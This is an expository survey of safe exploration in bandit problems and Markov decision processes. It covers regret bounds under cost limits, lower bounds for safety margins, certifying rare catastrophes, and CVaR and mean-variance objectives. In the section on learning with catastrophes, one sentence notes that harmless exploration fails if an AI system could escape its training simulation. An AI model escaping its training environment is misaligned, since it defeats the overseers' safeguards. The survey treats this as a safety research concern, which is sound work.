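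The regret bound for M-SafeUCB compares the toxicity of each tested dose with the limit, on the assumption that a more toxic dose is also more effective. An agent could treat only one type of patient, raise the dose for that type, and achieve low regret without learning much. Losalka and Scarlett therefore also prove that the algorithm finds the highest safe dose for all types of patient, with an error in toxicity that shrinks as the number of trials grows.

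This works well for drugs such as chemotherapy, where benefit and harm generally rise with the dose, but not for insulin in patients who depend on it, because a dose of zero is not safe for them.

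## Which costs of safety are unavoidable

The regret bounds for limits on cost contain the factor 1/s, where s is the initial margin. These are upper bounds for particular algorithms, and a better algorithm or a tighter proof might lower them. This happened with Safe-LUCB, whose T^(2/3) regret came from its two fixed phases, not from the safety limit. To show that some regret is unavoidable, we need a lower bound that holds for every algorithm that respects the limit.

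### The two-world argument

Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025) prove such a bound in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, using an example with two arms. The limit on expected cost is τ = 1/2. The cautious arm earns nothing and has a mean cost of 1/2 − ρ, so ρ is the largest margin below the limit that any strategy can achieve. The risky arm earns 1/2 in every round, but its mean cost depends on which of two worlds the agent is in, and the agent doesn't know which. In the safe world the risky arm's mean cost is exactly 1/2, and the best strategy is to always play it. In the unsafe world its mean cost is 1/2 + ε, slightly over the limit. Each observed cost is either 0 or 1.

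Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, a paper from October 2026, work out the same comparison with explicit constants. The argument has four steps:

1. The agent has to respect the limit in the unsafe world. If it plays the cautious arm with probability p, its expected cost there is (1 − p)(1/2 + ε) + p(1/2 − ρ). This is at most 1/2 only if p ≥ ε/(ε + ρ).
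2. The agent cannot tell the worlds apart. They differ only in the cost of the risky arm, and detecting a difference of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² trials. If ε = 1/(8√T), even T trials are too few, and the probability of any event differs by less than 1/4 between the two worlds.
3. The agent therefore has to use the cautious arm in the safe world as well. With probability at least 3/4 − δ, it plays that arm with an average probability of at least ε/(ε + ρ) there too.
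4. In the safe world, each round on the cautious arm loses 1/2. The regret is then at least T·ε/(2(ε + ρ)), which is at least √T/(32ρ) when ε is no larger than ρ.

In a run of a million rounds, ε is 0.000125. If ρ is 0.1, the agent must play the cautious arm about 1,250 times, which reduces its reward by about 620. If ρ is 0.01, it must play that arm about 12,300 times, which reduces its reward by about 6,200.

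The whole loss comes from uncertainty about the cost. The rewards are the same in both worlds and never change, so an agent that knew them in advance would lose just as much. The loss depends on ρ and not on s because the agent may dilute the risky arm with any arm it knows to be safe, including a safer one that it discovers along the way. Even an agent that knows the safest arm from the start cannot avoid this loss.

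The first step depends on how strict the limit is. In the unsafe world, an agent that always played the risky arm would exceed the limit by ε per round, or √T/8 in total, which is 125 over a million rounds. Stradi and colleagues therefore prove the √T/ρ bound for every algorithm whose total violation grows more slowly than √T, including those that occasionally break the limit. The proof does not apply to an agent that is allowed a total violation of order √T.

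### What a small initial margin adds

Pacchiano and colleagues prove a different lower bound, which depends on the initial margin. For K separate arms and a limit on expected cost, any algorithm has regret on some problem of at least the larger of

√((K − 1)T)/27 and (1 − r₀)/(21s²).

The first expression is the cost of ordinary learning, and the second comes from having to test an arm that may be unsafe.

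For example, when r₀ = 0.3 in their construction, the safe arm gives a reward of 0.3 and its cost is s below the threshold. A second arm gives a reward of 1, but its cost is 2s above the threshold, so the agent can play it at most a third of the time. Playing the safe arm in the remaining rounds gives an average reward of 0.53 per round. A third arm gives a reward of 0.6, and its cost is either s below the threshold or 2s above it. If the cost is below, the agent should replace the safe arm with the third arm in the mixture, which raises the average reward to 0.73. If the cost is above, each test of the third arm must be offset by two rounds on the safe arm. Those three rounds give a total reward of 1.2, while three rounds of the best mixture, which uses only the safe and second arms, would have given 1.6.

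The two possible costs of the third arm differ by only 3s, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The agent needs at least 1/(4s²) tests to tell them apart, which is 2,500 tests for s = 0.01. By the theorem, regret is then at least 333. With four arms, this lower bound exceeds the bound for ordinary learning until about 27 million rounds.

The theorem also applies only to runs of at least about 21.7/s² rounds, or 217,000 for a margin of s = 0.01. For a run of T rounds, the smallest margin it covers is about 4.7/√T. At that margin, the guaranteed minimum regret grows in proportion to T, so no algorithm can be guaranteed to learn much within the run.

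Pacchiano and colleagues obtain a similar bound for linear problems, with d√T in place of √(KT), even when each action must meet the limit on its own. In a linear model, a mixture of arms can be a single action, so the same example applies.

These lower bounds still left a gap below the upper bound. With T = 1,000,000 rounds, an initial margin of s = 0.01 and a largest margin of ρ = 0.25, the upper bound √T/s is 100,000, while the lower bounds 1/s² and √T/ρ are 10,000 and 4,000, ignoring constants and the number of arms. It was therefore unclear whether a small initial margin has to hurt an agent's performance for the whole run, even if much safer strategies exist.

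### Finding a safer baseline first

Zuo and Stradi answer this question for a more general problem called a Markov decision process. Each of T episodes has L steps, and at each step the agent is in some state, chooses an action and moves to a new state at random. A bandit problem is the special case with one state and one step. A policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in every state, replaces the arm, and the limit applies to the policy's expected total cost over an episode. The costs come from a fixed distribution, but the rewards can change in any way from one episode to the next. The agent starts with a baseline policy whose cost it knows to be at least s below the limit.

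Stradi and colleagues designed the algorithm S-OPS (Safe Optimistic Policy Search) for this problem. In each episode, it picks a promising policy from those that would meet the limit if costs were at their optimistic values, then mixes that policy with the baseline according to the mixing rule. They proved regret of order √T/s² for margins below 1.

Zuo and Stradi keep the algorithm and improve the proof. Let λ be the probability of playing the baseline and w the pessimistic cost of the new policy. When w is above τ, the mixing rule sets λ so that

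λ·s = (1 − λ)·(w − τ).

The agent therefore uses the baseline often only if it rarely runs the new policy or is very uncertain about that policy's cost. Each run of the new policy provides data that reduce this uncertainty. The excess w − τ, weighted by the probability 1 − λ of running the new policy, sums to at most order √T over all episodes. Dividing by s gives a bound of order √T/s.

The earlier proof counted the excess in full and corrected for this with the smallest possible value of 1 − λ, which is proportional to s. This added a second factor of 1/s to the bound, due only to the proof method. With s = 0.01, removing that factor makes the bound 100 times smaller.

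The remaining factor of 1/s can also shrink if the agent first looks for a better baseline. Zuo and Stradi propose a method for this called MA-OPS (Margin-Adaptive Optimistic Policy Search):

1. The agent uses optimistic costs to estimate the largest margin that any policy could have, and selects the policy that would achieve it.
2. If the original baseline's margin is at least half that estimate, the agent keeps the baseline and ends the search.
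3. Otherwise, it works out the selected policy's margin with pessimistic costs. If this is at least half the optimistic estimate, the policy becomes the new baseline and the search ends.
4. If neither margin is large enough, the agent mixes the selected policy with the original baseline, following the mixing rule, until it has run the selected policy once. It then updates its estimates and starts again.

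With high probability, the agent stays within the limit throughout the search and finds a baseline with a margin of at least ρ/2. It then runs S-OPS with this baseline, which gives regret of order √T/ρ.

The search takes on the order of 1/(sρ) episodes, however long the whole run is. After n runs of new policies, the optimistic and pessimistic margins differ by about 1/√n, and the search must end once this difference is below ρ/2. This takes on the order of 1/ρ² runs. If a policy's pessimistic cost is e above the limit, the mixing rule requires about e/s episodes on the original baseline for each run of that policy. The excess e is never larger than the difference between the two margins, and over 1/ρ² runs those differences add up to about 1/ρ. Dividing this sum by s gives the length of the search.

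The total regret of MA-OPS is of order √T/ρ + 1/(sρ). The following figures are for a million episodes and s = 0.01, without constants:

| Regret bound | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| S-OPS, original proof: √T/s² | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| S-OPS, new proof: √T/s | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| MA-OPS: √T/ρ + 1/(sρ) | 4,400 | 110,000 |

For ρ = 0.25, the search accounts for only 400 of the 4,400. The small initial margin slows learning only during this search at the start. After that, the speed of learning depends on the larger margin. If the original baseline is already the safest policy, the search finds nothing safer and adds to the bound.

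These figures also leave out the size of the problem. With five-step episodes, 20 states and five actions, the search term is a million times larger. For s = 0.01 and ρ = 0.25, the bound then stays above the agent's maximum possible loss for about the first 88 million episodes, even without the constants and logarithms.

### Why the search cannot be much shorter

To show that the search cost is unavoidable, Zuo and Stradi use a second pair of worlds. The baseline earns nothing and has a cost s below the limit. Two other arms each earn 1. One has a cost ρ below the limit and the other has a cost 2ρ above it, but the agent doesn't know which is which.

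A mixture that is safe in both worlds can give the two unknown arms a total probability of at most 2s/(ρ + 2s). For s = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, the agent can therefore try them in at most one round in six on average. It needs on the order of 1/ρ² trials to tell the arms apart and can make at most about 2s/ρ trials per round, so learning which is better takes on the order of 1/(sρ) rounds. If s is at most ρ/4, its average loss in each of these rounds is at least 2/3.

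Together with the earlier pair of worlds, this gives a lower bound of order √T/ρ + 1/(sρ). It matches MA-OPS in its dependence on T, s and ρ, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem covers margins with s ≤ ρ ≤ 1/8, failure probabilities of at most 1/16 and runs of at least 1/(sρ) rounds. Both examples have a single state, three arms and fixed rewards, so the bound also applies to ordinary bandit problems.

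The theorem shows how the loss from the search grows as the margins shrink, but its constants are too small to predict that loss in a particular case. For s = 0.001 and ρ = 0.1, the proof guarantees only that the loss is at least about 9, although 1/(sρ) is 10,000.

The new bound is consistent with the 1/s² bound of Pacchiano and colleagues. In their example, no arm has a lower cost than the safe arm, so s = ρ and 1/(sρ) equals 1/s². For s = 0.01 and ρ = 0.25, 1/s² is 10,000, which is higher than the 4,400 for MA-OPS. The 1/s² figure is higher because that bound applies to the hardest problem with the same initial margin, where there is no safer arm to find.

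### Why some costs are added and others multiply

The reward floor of Wu and colleagues adds only a term of order K/(α·r₀) to the regret. To compare this with a cost limit, suppose K = 4, T = 1,000,000, r₀ = 0.5, and both α·r₀ and s are 0.01. Without constants and logarithms, ordinary learning has a regret of 2,000. The reward floor raises this to 2,400, while the cost limit raises the bound for OPB to 102,000.

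The two-world argument helps explain the difference. Suppose each arm the agent plays must earn at least (1 − α)·r₀. An arm might earn exactly that much in one world and slightly less in another. The agent cannot tell whether the arm is allowed, but it loses no reward by avoiding the arm, which earns less than the default arm in both worlds.

Any arm better than the default is at least α·r₀ above the floor. Once the agent knows the arm's reward accurately enough to confirm this, the floor no longer prevents the agent from playing it. When the floor applies to total reward, the agent can stop playing the default arm because of the same margin.

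When cost is separate from reward, an arm close to the limit can also be the most rewarding one, as the risky arm was. With mixtures, the best permitted choice is exactly at the limit τ unless the most rewarding arm is safe by itself. If the mixture's cost were below τ, the agent could earn more by moving a little probability to a forbidden arm with a higher reward. The same is true of a drug dose if both benefit and harm rise with the dose.

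When the best choice is exactly at the limit, the agent can never stop mixing in the safe action. If the safe action has margin ρ, the resulting losses add up to order √T/ρ. Ordinary learning also has regret of order √T, so these continuing losses multiply the usual rate by a factor of order 1/ρ.

### When the factor shrinks

If this explanation is right, safety should cause less loss when the safe action is nearly as good as the best one. The agent still has to play the safe action just as often, but it loses less each time. In the two-world example with ρ = 0.1 and a million rounds, the loss falls from about 620 to 25 if the cautious arm's reward is only 0.02 lower than the risky arm's.

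The earlier calculation bounds the mixing rule's total loss by 2(r⋆ − r₀)√T/s, where r⋆ is the best action's reward. The ratio of the reward gap to the margin therefore matters more than the margin alone. Suppose a baseline has a margin of 0.01 and earns 0.02 less than the best policy, while the safest policy has a margin of 0.25 and earns 0.5 less. The ratio is 2 in both cases, so switching to the safest policy gains nothing and the search for it is wasted. MA-OPS would still switch, because it chooses a baseline by margin and ignores reward. This matters for a company whose current policy is profitable but close to the limit.

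The cost should also stop growing if the best action is strictly inside the safe set. Suppose its cost is g below the threshold and the agent knows that cost to within 1/√n after n trials. Its pessimistic estimate is then τ − g + 1/√n, which falls to τ after 1/g² trials. Until then, the mixing rule requires about (1/√n − g)/s rounds on the safe action for each trial. These add up to at most 1/(s·g). For s = 0.1, the approximate upper limits are:

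| Distance g below the threshold | Rounds on the safe action in a run of 1 million | In a run of 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0 | 20,000 | 200,000 |

Unless g is zero, the agent eventually establishes that the best action is safe and can stop mixing. Safety then adds a fixed amount of regret, as it does under the reward floor. Safe-LUCB also does better in this case, but it needs a lower bound on g in advance to guarantee √T regret. A mixing agent doesn't need this bound to stop mixing, because its pessimistic estimate falls below the threshold as it collects data.

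The calculation covers only the rounds the agent spends on the safe action while it tests the best one. OPB's enlarged reward bonus also makes it test inferior arms longer, so its proved bound still contains the factor 1/s even if the best action is well inside the safe set.

A simulation by Pacchiano and colleagues includes such a case. The actions had ten features, doing nothing was safe, and each action had to stay within the threshold on its own. At a threshold of 0.8, the best action was allowed because it had a cost below 0.561. Learning was harder at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.2. But as in the OPB simulations, a lower threshold also meant a smaller initial margin, so it is unclear how much the best action's position relative to the threshold mattered.

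A company can create a gap deliberately by enforcing the limit τ but measuring its regret against the best strategy that costs at most τ − g. This reduces the regret, partly because the comparison is easier. In Chen and colleagues' two-arm example, the harmful arm earns 0.5 more than the harmless one and costs 1 more, so lowering the target cost by 0.01 reduces the best mixture's reward by 0.005 per round. Over a million rounds, that leaves 5,000 in reward out of the regret.

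### Bounds that depend on the data

Lower bounds describe the worst case, and few real problems are so unfavourable. In the two-world argument, the difference between the worlds even depends on the length of the run, so that T rounds are never quite enough to detect it.

*Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (Genalti, Stradi and colleagues, 2025) gives bounds that are smaller for easier problems. There are K separate arms with losses between 0 and 1, where a loss is 1 minus the reward. The losses can follow any sequence, but the costs come from a fixed distribution. This restriction is necessary because Mannor and colleagues proved in 2009 that if both can follow any sequence, no algorithm can guarantee that regret and total violation both grow more slowly than T.

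The agent knows the strategy with the largest margin and its exact costs, so s = ρ. The algorithm, SOLB (Safe OMD with Log-Barrier), uses a standard method for changing losses to propose a strategy. It then mixes this with the known safe strategy until the pessimistic cost is within the limit. Without logarithms, its regret is at most of order

K·Δ·√T/ρ + √(K·ω·T)/ρ.

Δ is the root-mean-square difference in loss between the safe strategy and the best one over all rounds, and ω is the best strategy's average loss. Genalti and colleagues call the first term the "Safety Complexity" and the second the "Bandit Complexity". The safety term is small if the safe strategy performs almost as well as the best one, which agrees with the earlier test. The bandit term is small if the best strategy rarely fails.

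With four arms, a million rounds and ρ = 0.1, the two terms add up to about 34,000 when Δ and ω are both 0.5, but to 2,800 when Δ is 0.02 and ω is 0.01. Regret can therefore differ greatly for the same margin.

The corresponding lower bound is of order

Δ·√T/ρ + √(ω·T).

For given Δ and ω, every algorithm has at least this much regret on some sequence of losses. The factor 1/ρ in the safety term is therefore unavoidable on easier problems too, but it multiplies a smaller quantity. In the two-world example, the best arm can have zero loss, so ω is zero and the entire lower bound comes from the safety term.

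The bandit term has a factor of 1/ρ in the upper bound but not in the lower one. Genalti and colleagues conjecture that a better upper bound would not need it. Removing the factor could matter a lot in practice. Suppose only 3% of visitors click on the best advertisement and 2% click on the safe one. Then ω is 0.97 and Δ is about 0.01. With the other numbers as before, the safety term is 400 and the bandit term is about 19,700. If the conjecture is correct, the bandit term would fall to about 1,970, so most of the apparent loss from caution in this example may come from the proof.

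The figures for SOLB are also only a guide to how regret grows in long runs. One step of the proof contains a term of order K/ρ⁶ that the final bound omits. For four arms and ρ = 0.1, this term is four million, which is more regret than the agent could accumulate in a million rounds. The term grows at most logarithmically with T, so it matters less in longer runs. For a run of ordinary length, however, the theorem gives no useful limit on the regret.

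## Failure probability, rare harm and aversion to bad outcomes

The problem determines the margins s and ρ, but a designer can make the agent more cautious by lowering the failure probability δ, the rate q at which an arm is allowed to cause a catastrophe, or the fraction θ of worst outcomes by which the agent judges each arm. These three parameters affect learning very differently, even when set to the same value, such as 0.05 or 0.001. Dividing δ by ten usually matters little, dividing q by ten requires about ten times as many trials, and dividing θ by ten can roughly triple the regret.

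### The failure probability

δ limits the probability that the guarantee fails at any point in the run, not the share of rounds in which the agent does harm. When the guarantee fails, the agent may break the limit many times. A company that runs 1,000 independent agents with δ = 0.05 can expect the guarantee to fail for up to about 50 of them.

A lower δ costs little if the outcomes are sub-Gaussian, which means that extreme values are at least as rare as under a normal distribution. Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012), in *Bandits with heavy tail*, give the standard interval for this case. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average of n outcomes exceeds the true mean by no more than

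√(2v·log(1/δ)/n),

where v measures the spread of the outcomes. Outcomes between 0 and 1 always qualify, with v = 1/4. Cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.000001 raises log(1/δ) from 3.0 to 13.8, so the interval becomes 2.1 times as wide. The agent needs 4.6 times as much data for the same precision, but the chance of failure is 50,000 times smaller.

In a bandit problem, the effect is smaller still because many intervals have to be correct at once. With four arms and a million rounds, log(1/δ) becomes about log(4,000,000/δ), which rises from 18.2 to 29.0, so the intervals widen by 26%.

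### When outcomes have heavy tails

This changes if extreme outcomes are more common. If the agent knows only that the variance is at most v, Bubeck and colleagues prove an interval of √(3v/(δn)) for the plain average. The same cut in δ then makes the interval 224 times as wide, and the agent needs 50,000 times as much data to restore its original width. A better proof could improve only the constant. If an arm's cost is usually zero but very occasionally enormous, one such cost can make the average far too high, and the chance of this does not fall exponentially as the sample grows.

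The median-of-means estimate restores the logarithmic dependence on 1/δ. It divides the data into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. An extreme outcome affects only its own block's average, and the median is far from the true mean only if at least half the averages are. Each average is far off with probability at most 1/4, so the chance that at least half are far off falls exponentially with the number of blocks. The method uses 24 blocks for δ = 0.05 and 111 for δ = 0.000001.

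Algorithms learn more slowly when outcomes have infinite variance, even if they use robust estimates. If the average of |outcome|^1.5 is finite but the variance is not, the number of trials needed to detect a gap of Δ grows as 1/Δ³ instead of 1/Δ², and the worst-case regret is of order T^(2/3) instead of √T. Bubeck and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on these rates, except by logarithmic factors in the worst-case regret.

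According to *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2021), if an algorithm uses plain averages and lowers δ during the run, its intervals eventually grow instead of shrinking, and it ends up exploring at random. A strictly safe agent with the same intervals would instead stay with its safe action.

Robust estimates also depend on knowing in advance how spread out the outcomes are. *Visible Tails* (Do and Nguyen, November 2026) studies what an agent can do without this knowledge. A long run of low rewards may come from a poor arm, or from an excellent one whose rare large rewards have not yet appeared. A reward with probability p typically takes about 1/p trials to appear.

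Do and Nguyen's algorithm still has regret of order log T if the hidden rewards add at most a known multiple of the uncertainty suggested by the other rewards to the best arm's mean. If the agent does not know the multiple, no algorithm can guarantee logarithmic regret on every such problem. The same ambiguity affects costs, since a long run of low costs may come from a harmless arm or from one whose rare disasters have not yet happened.

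### Certifying that catastrophes are rare

Suppose an arm either causes a catastrophe or does not, and the designer will tolerate a rate of at most q. This resembles the limit on realised costs, but the agent now assumes nothing about the noise and has to learn the rate from trials. If the true rate is q, the chance of n trials without a catastrophe is (1 − q)ⁿ, or about e^(−qn). For this chance to be at most δ, the agent needs about

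n = log(1/δ)/q

trials without a catastrophe:

| Tolerated rate q | Trials for δ = 0.05 | Trials for δ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 300 | about 1,400 |
| 0.001 | about 3,000 | about 13,800 |
| 0.000001 | about 3 million | about 13.8 million |

An arm's true catastrophe rate has to be far below q for the arm to pass this test reliably. If the rate is 0.0005, half the tolerated rate of 0.001, the arm completes 3,000 trials without a catastrophe only 22% of the time. To pass with 95% probability, its rate has to be about 1 in 58,000 or lower.

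The test can also do harm. If the agent drops each arm after its first catastrophe, 20 dangerous arms can still cause 20 catastrophes. In *Learning with catastrophes*, Paul Christiano defines a catastrophe as an event that we would not accept even once, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian at 65 mph in a residential area. By that definition, the test is unacceptable unless the trials are simulated.

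### Catastrophe as a large penalty

*Online Learning 2*, an Alignment Forum post subtitled "Bandit learning with catastrophes", develops an idea of Jessica Taylor's for training AI systems to avoid rare catastrophes. The learner first explores in a phase where catastrophic choices do no real harm, because they are simulated or because human overseers only evaluate them. It then chooses one arm for real use. In each situation, an arm earns a reward of at most b and has some probability C of causing a catastrophe. Its payoff is

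reward − C/q.

An arm with a catastrophe rate of q therefore loses 1 on average. Enough extra reward can make up for a higher rate, so q sets a trade-off between reward and catastrophes rather than a strict limit.

The learner wants an arm whose average payoff is within ε of the best. A standard algorithm, Median Elimination, needs a number of trials of order

K·(b + 1/q)²·log(1/δ)/ε²,

because the payoffs range from −1/q to b. For b = 1, q = 0.001, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 300 million trials per arm, ignoring constants. Without the penalty, it would be about 300.

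Most of this increase comes from a method that uses only the range of the payoffs and does not account for how rarely the penalty occurs. In the certification problem, Hoeffding's inequality, which also uses only the range, requires about 1.5 million trials without a catastrophe to show that the catastrophe rate is below 0.001, while the direct calculation requires 3,000.

The learner can account for rarity by using the variance. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives an inequality, empirical Bernstein, that estimates the variance from the data. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the true mean exceeds the average by more than

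√(2·(estimated variance)·log(2/δ)/n) + 7·log(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

with probability at most δ. If no catastrophe has occurred, the estimated variance is zero and only the second term remains. It falls to 0.001 after about 8,600 trials.

*Variance-Dependent Best Arm Identification* (2021) applies the same principle to finding the best arm. For payoffs between 0 and 1, its algorithm needs on the order of σ²/Δ² + 1/Δ trials of each arm, ignoring logarithmic factors, where σ² is the arm's variance and Δ its gap. To apply this result, we can divide the payoffs in the example by about 1,000. The gap of 0.1 then becomes 0.0001, and an arm with a catastrophe rate of 0.001 has a variance of about 0.001. The sum is about 110,000, or 330,000 after multiplying by log(1/δ), which is about 900 times less than 300 million. Halving q now roughly doubles the number of trials instead of quadrupling it.

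### Searching where catastrophes are likely

The remedy in *Online Learning 2* is to present the learner with dangerous situations more often. Each arm has a risk distribution over the situations in which its catastrophes occur. The learner does not know this distribution but has a guess. The post assumes that the guess contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it assigns every situation at least 1/a of its probability under the true risk distribution, for a known number a.

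Suppose an automatic driver crashes in dense fog and at no other time, and dense fog occurs on one drive in 1,000. If one simulated drive in ten takes place in fog, a is 10 and the learner encounters a crash after about ten drives instead of 1,000. Fog is 100 times as common in the simulation as on real roads, so the learner counts each crash as a hundredth of a crash. The estimated crash rate is then 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, the true rate.

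The learner also caps the penalty at a·(b + ε). This does not affect the choice of arm, because the post assumes that some arm never causes a catastrophe. With rewards of at least zero, the best payoff is then at least zero. An arm risky enough to reach the cap is so much worse than this that it cannot be within ε of the best. The number of trials falls to order

K·(b + a·(b + ε))²·log(1/δ)/ε².

With the earlier numbers, this is about 43,000 per arm for a = 10 and 3.7 million for a = 100. When a is about 900, it reaches 300 million and the advantage disappears.

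A commenter on the post objected that the square of a probably arises because the analysis does not use the fact that the target rate of catastrophes is zero. The learner could test each arm repeatedly on situations drawn from the guess. If each situation either always or never leads to a catastrophe, a dangerous arm fails each test with probability at least 1/a. For a = 10 and δ = 0.05, about 30 tests without a catastrophe would be enough, however small q is. The reply accepted that the square is "almost certainly unnecessary" and said that the main point was to replace 1/q with a.

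A good guess has to cover every situation in which any arm could cause a catastrophe, and according to the post, finding one may be very hard. If the simulator includes fog but not ice, a driver that crashes only on ice passes every test. The learner must also know how often each situation occurs in real use, and its exploration must be harmless. The post notes that this last condition would fail if an AI system could escape its training simulation.

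The sequel, *Online learning 3 adversarial bandit learning with catastrophes*, considers values of q as small as 10⁻²⁰ and again assumes that one arm has no risk. Certifying such a low rate by ordinary trials would take about 9.5 million years at a million trials per second, so some knowledge of where to look is necessary.

### Judging an arm by its worst outcomes

A risk-averse agent may care about bad outcomes without setting a limit on them. For example, it may maximize conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean of the worst fraction θ of outcomes. Suppose one treatment has a value of 1 for 97% of patients and 0 for the rest, while another always has a value of 0.6. The first has the higher mean, but its worst 5% of outcomes consists of 3% at 0 and 2% at 1. Its CVaR at θ = 0.05 is therefore 0.4, compared with 0.6 for the second, so the agent prefers the second.

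Under this objective, the agent may try any arm, so it may cause many bad outcomes while searching for an arm with few.

Learning is slower because most outcomes provide little information about the worst 5%. If outcomes vary continuously, the CVaR is the mean of those below the 5% quantile, where only about one trial in 20 falls. After n trials, the agent is effectively averaging θn outcomes, so its error is of order 1/√(θn). For θ = 0.05, it needs 20 times as many trials as it would to estimate an ordinary mean with the same accuracy.

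The general formula for CVaR leads to the same rate. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, write it as the largest value, over all numbers z, of

z − (mean of max(0, z − outcome))/θ.

At the best z, which is the θ-quantile, the shortfall max(0, z − outcome) is positive with probability at most θ. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the variance of the shortfall is therefore at most θ, and its average has an error of order √(θ/n). Dividing by θ gives an error of order 1/√(θn).

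An analysis that ignores this small variance gives an error of order 1/(θ√n), which is 4.5 times larger for θ = 0.05. *Risk-Averse Learning with Varying Risk Levels* (2025) uses an inequality of this kind, in which the error in CVaR is at most 1/θ times the range of the outcomes times the error in the estimated distribution. The inequality holds for any bounded outcomes, but it overstates how hard learning is.

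Wang and colleagues also prove that some slowdown is unavoidable. For θ below 1/2 and long enough runs, any algorithm has regret on some problem of at least

√((K − 1)T/θ)/(24e),

where regret is the CVaR lost compared with the best arm, summed over the rounds. Their proof compares two arms that either succeed or fail. With θ = 0.05, an arm that fails 5% of the time has a CVaR of 0, and one that fails 4% of the time has a CVaR of 0.2. Telling them apart takes on the order of 0.05/0.01² = 500 trials, compared with 1/0.2² = 25 for a gap of 0.2 in an ordinary mean.

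Their algorithm, Bernstein-UCB, has regret of order √(KT/θ), which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. For four arms, a million rounds and θ = 0.05, √(KT/θ) is about 8,900, compared with 2,000 for ordinary learning. With its constants and δ = 0.05, the full bound exceeds one million, the most the agent could lose, so it doesn't limit the regret in a run of this length.

For fixed arms, regret still grows only with log T. *Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits* (2020) gives a lower bound based on how much a worse arm's distribution would have to change to make that arm the best. Changing an arm's failure rate from 5% to 4% hardly alters its distribution, so by this bound an agent with a million rounds has to try the worse arm about 11,400 times. An agent comparing the means of two arms with success rates of 50% and 70% has to try the worse one only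 about 160 times, though the gap in means is 0.2, the same as the gap in CVaR between the first two arms.

The 2020 paper also presents the first algorithms that match this bound, for certain kinds of bounded reward. *Asymptotic Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Risk-Averse Bandits with Sub-Gaussian Rewards* (Chang, 2026) extends the result to any risk measure that changes continuously with the reward distribution. The algorithm repeatedly assigns random weights to each arm's past rewards, calculates the risk measure from the weighted rewards and plays the arm with the best result. The proof requires rewards that vary continuously, so it doesn't cover arms that only succeed or fail.

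The effect of the risk level also depends on what it applies to. *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) applies CVaR to the regret of whole runs rather than the outcome of each round. Its lower bound grows with √(log(1/(4θ))), where θ is now the fraction of worst runs, so going from the worst 5% of runs to the worst 0.0001% raises the bound only by a factor of 2.8. A risk level for whole runs therefore behaves much like δ.

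The agent in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is averse to its own uncertainty about the arms. As this aversion increases, the bound on its risk-adjusted regret shrinks relative to the bound on its conventional regret. A low risk-adjusted bound does not show that the agent finds the arm with the best mean sooner.

### Mean and variance

Another common objective, from portfolio theory, is to minimise

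variance − m × mean,

where m is the amount of extra variance the agent accepts for one more unit of mean reward. *Risk-Aversion in Multi-armed Bandits* (2013) introduced this objective to bandits and asked whether it makes learning fundamentally harder. The answer depends on whose variance counts.

Vakili and Zhao (2016), in *Risk-Averse Multi-Armed Bandit Problems under Mean-Variance Measure*, measure how much the rewards fluctuate over the whole run, as the 2013 paper does. They prove that the worst-case regret is then at least of order T^(2/3), and an algorithm from the 2013 paper achieves this rate.

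The reason is that switching between arms itself adds variance. Suppose two arms have means 0.4 apart but nearly equal scores, because the one with the higher mean also varies more. Detecting a gap of Δ in their scores takes about 1/Δ² trials of each. Every trial of the arm the agent uses less adds about 0.4² = 0.16 to the total variance, however small Δ is. Testing therefore adds regret of order 1/Δ², while choosing the wrong arm adds Δ·T. These are equal when Δ is T^(−1/3), which makes the regret of order T^(2/3). In an ordinary bandit problem, each test adds only Δ, so the two are equal when Δ is T^(−1/2) and the regret is of order √T.

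*Decision Variance in Risk-Averse Online Learning* (Vakili, Boukouvalas and Zhao, 2018) measures variance separately in each round but includes the randomness in the agent's choice of arm. Worst-case regret is then proportional to the number of rounds, T, even if the agent sees the rewards of all the arms. Whatever threshold of evidence the agent uses for switching arms, there will be some pair for which the evidence is so close to the threshold that luck determines which arm it plays. If the agent is equally likely to play either arm and their means are 0.4 apart, this adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.04 to the variance in every round, or 40,000 over a million rounds.

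| Variance that counts | Worst-case regret | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Each arm's own variance | about √T | comparing the arms themselves |
| Fluctuation of rewards over the run | T^(2/3) | volatility of an investment |
| Each round's variance, including the choice of arm | T | clinical trials, according to Vakili and colleagues |

With fixed gaps, regret can be of order log T under all three definitions. The linear rate is also less worrying for a clinical trial than it looks. Before the trial begins, both the thousandth patient's treatment and its effect are uncertain. By the time that patient arrives, the doctor has chosen the treatment, and only the variance of its effect remains. If that variance is the risk that matters, the first row applies.

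### Privacy as a source of uncertainty

Protecting people's data can also slow safe learning. *The Safety-Privacy Tradeoff in Linear Bandits* (Zibaie, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) considers a coordinator who chooses actions for many people under a shared safety limit. For example, an electricity company may set prices without knowing how customers will respond, but must keep total demand within what the network can carry. Under local differential privacy, each customer adds random noise to their response before sharing it, so the company can infer little from any single report.

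The main part of each confidence interval is proportional to √(R² + σ²), where R is the scale of the ordinary noise and σ is the standard deviation of the privacy noise. Responses lie between −1 and 1, so with R = 1 and a probability of 0.01 that the privacy guarantee fails, a privacy parameter of 1 requires σ = 6.2. The company then needs about 40 times as much data for the same precision as it would without privacy noise. A privacy parameter of 0.1, which gives stronger privacy, requires σ = 62 and about 3,900 times as much data.

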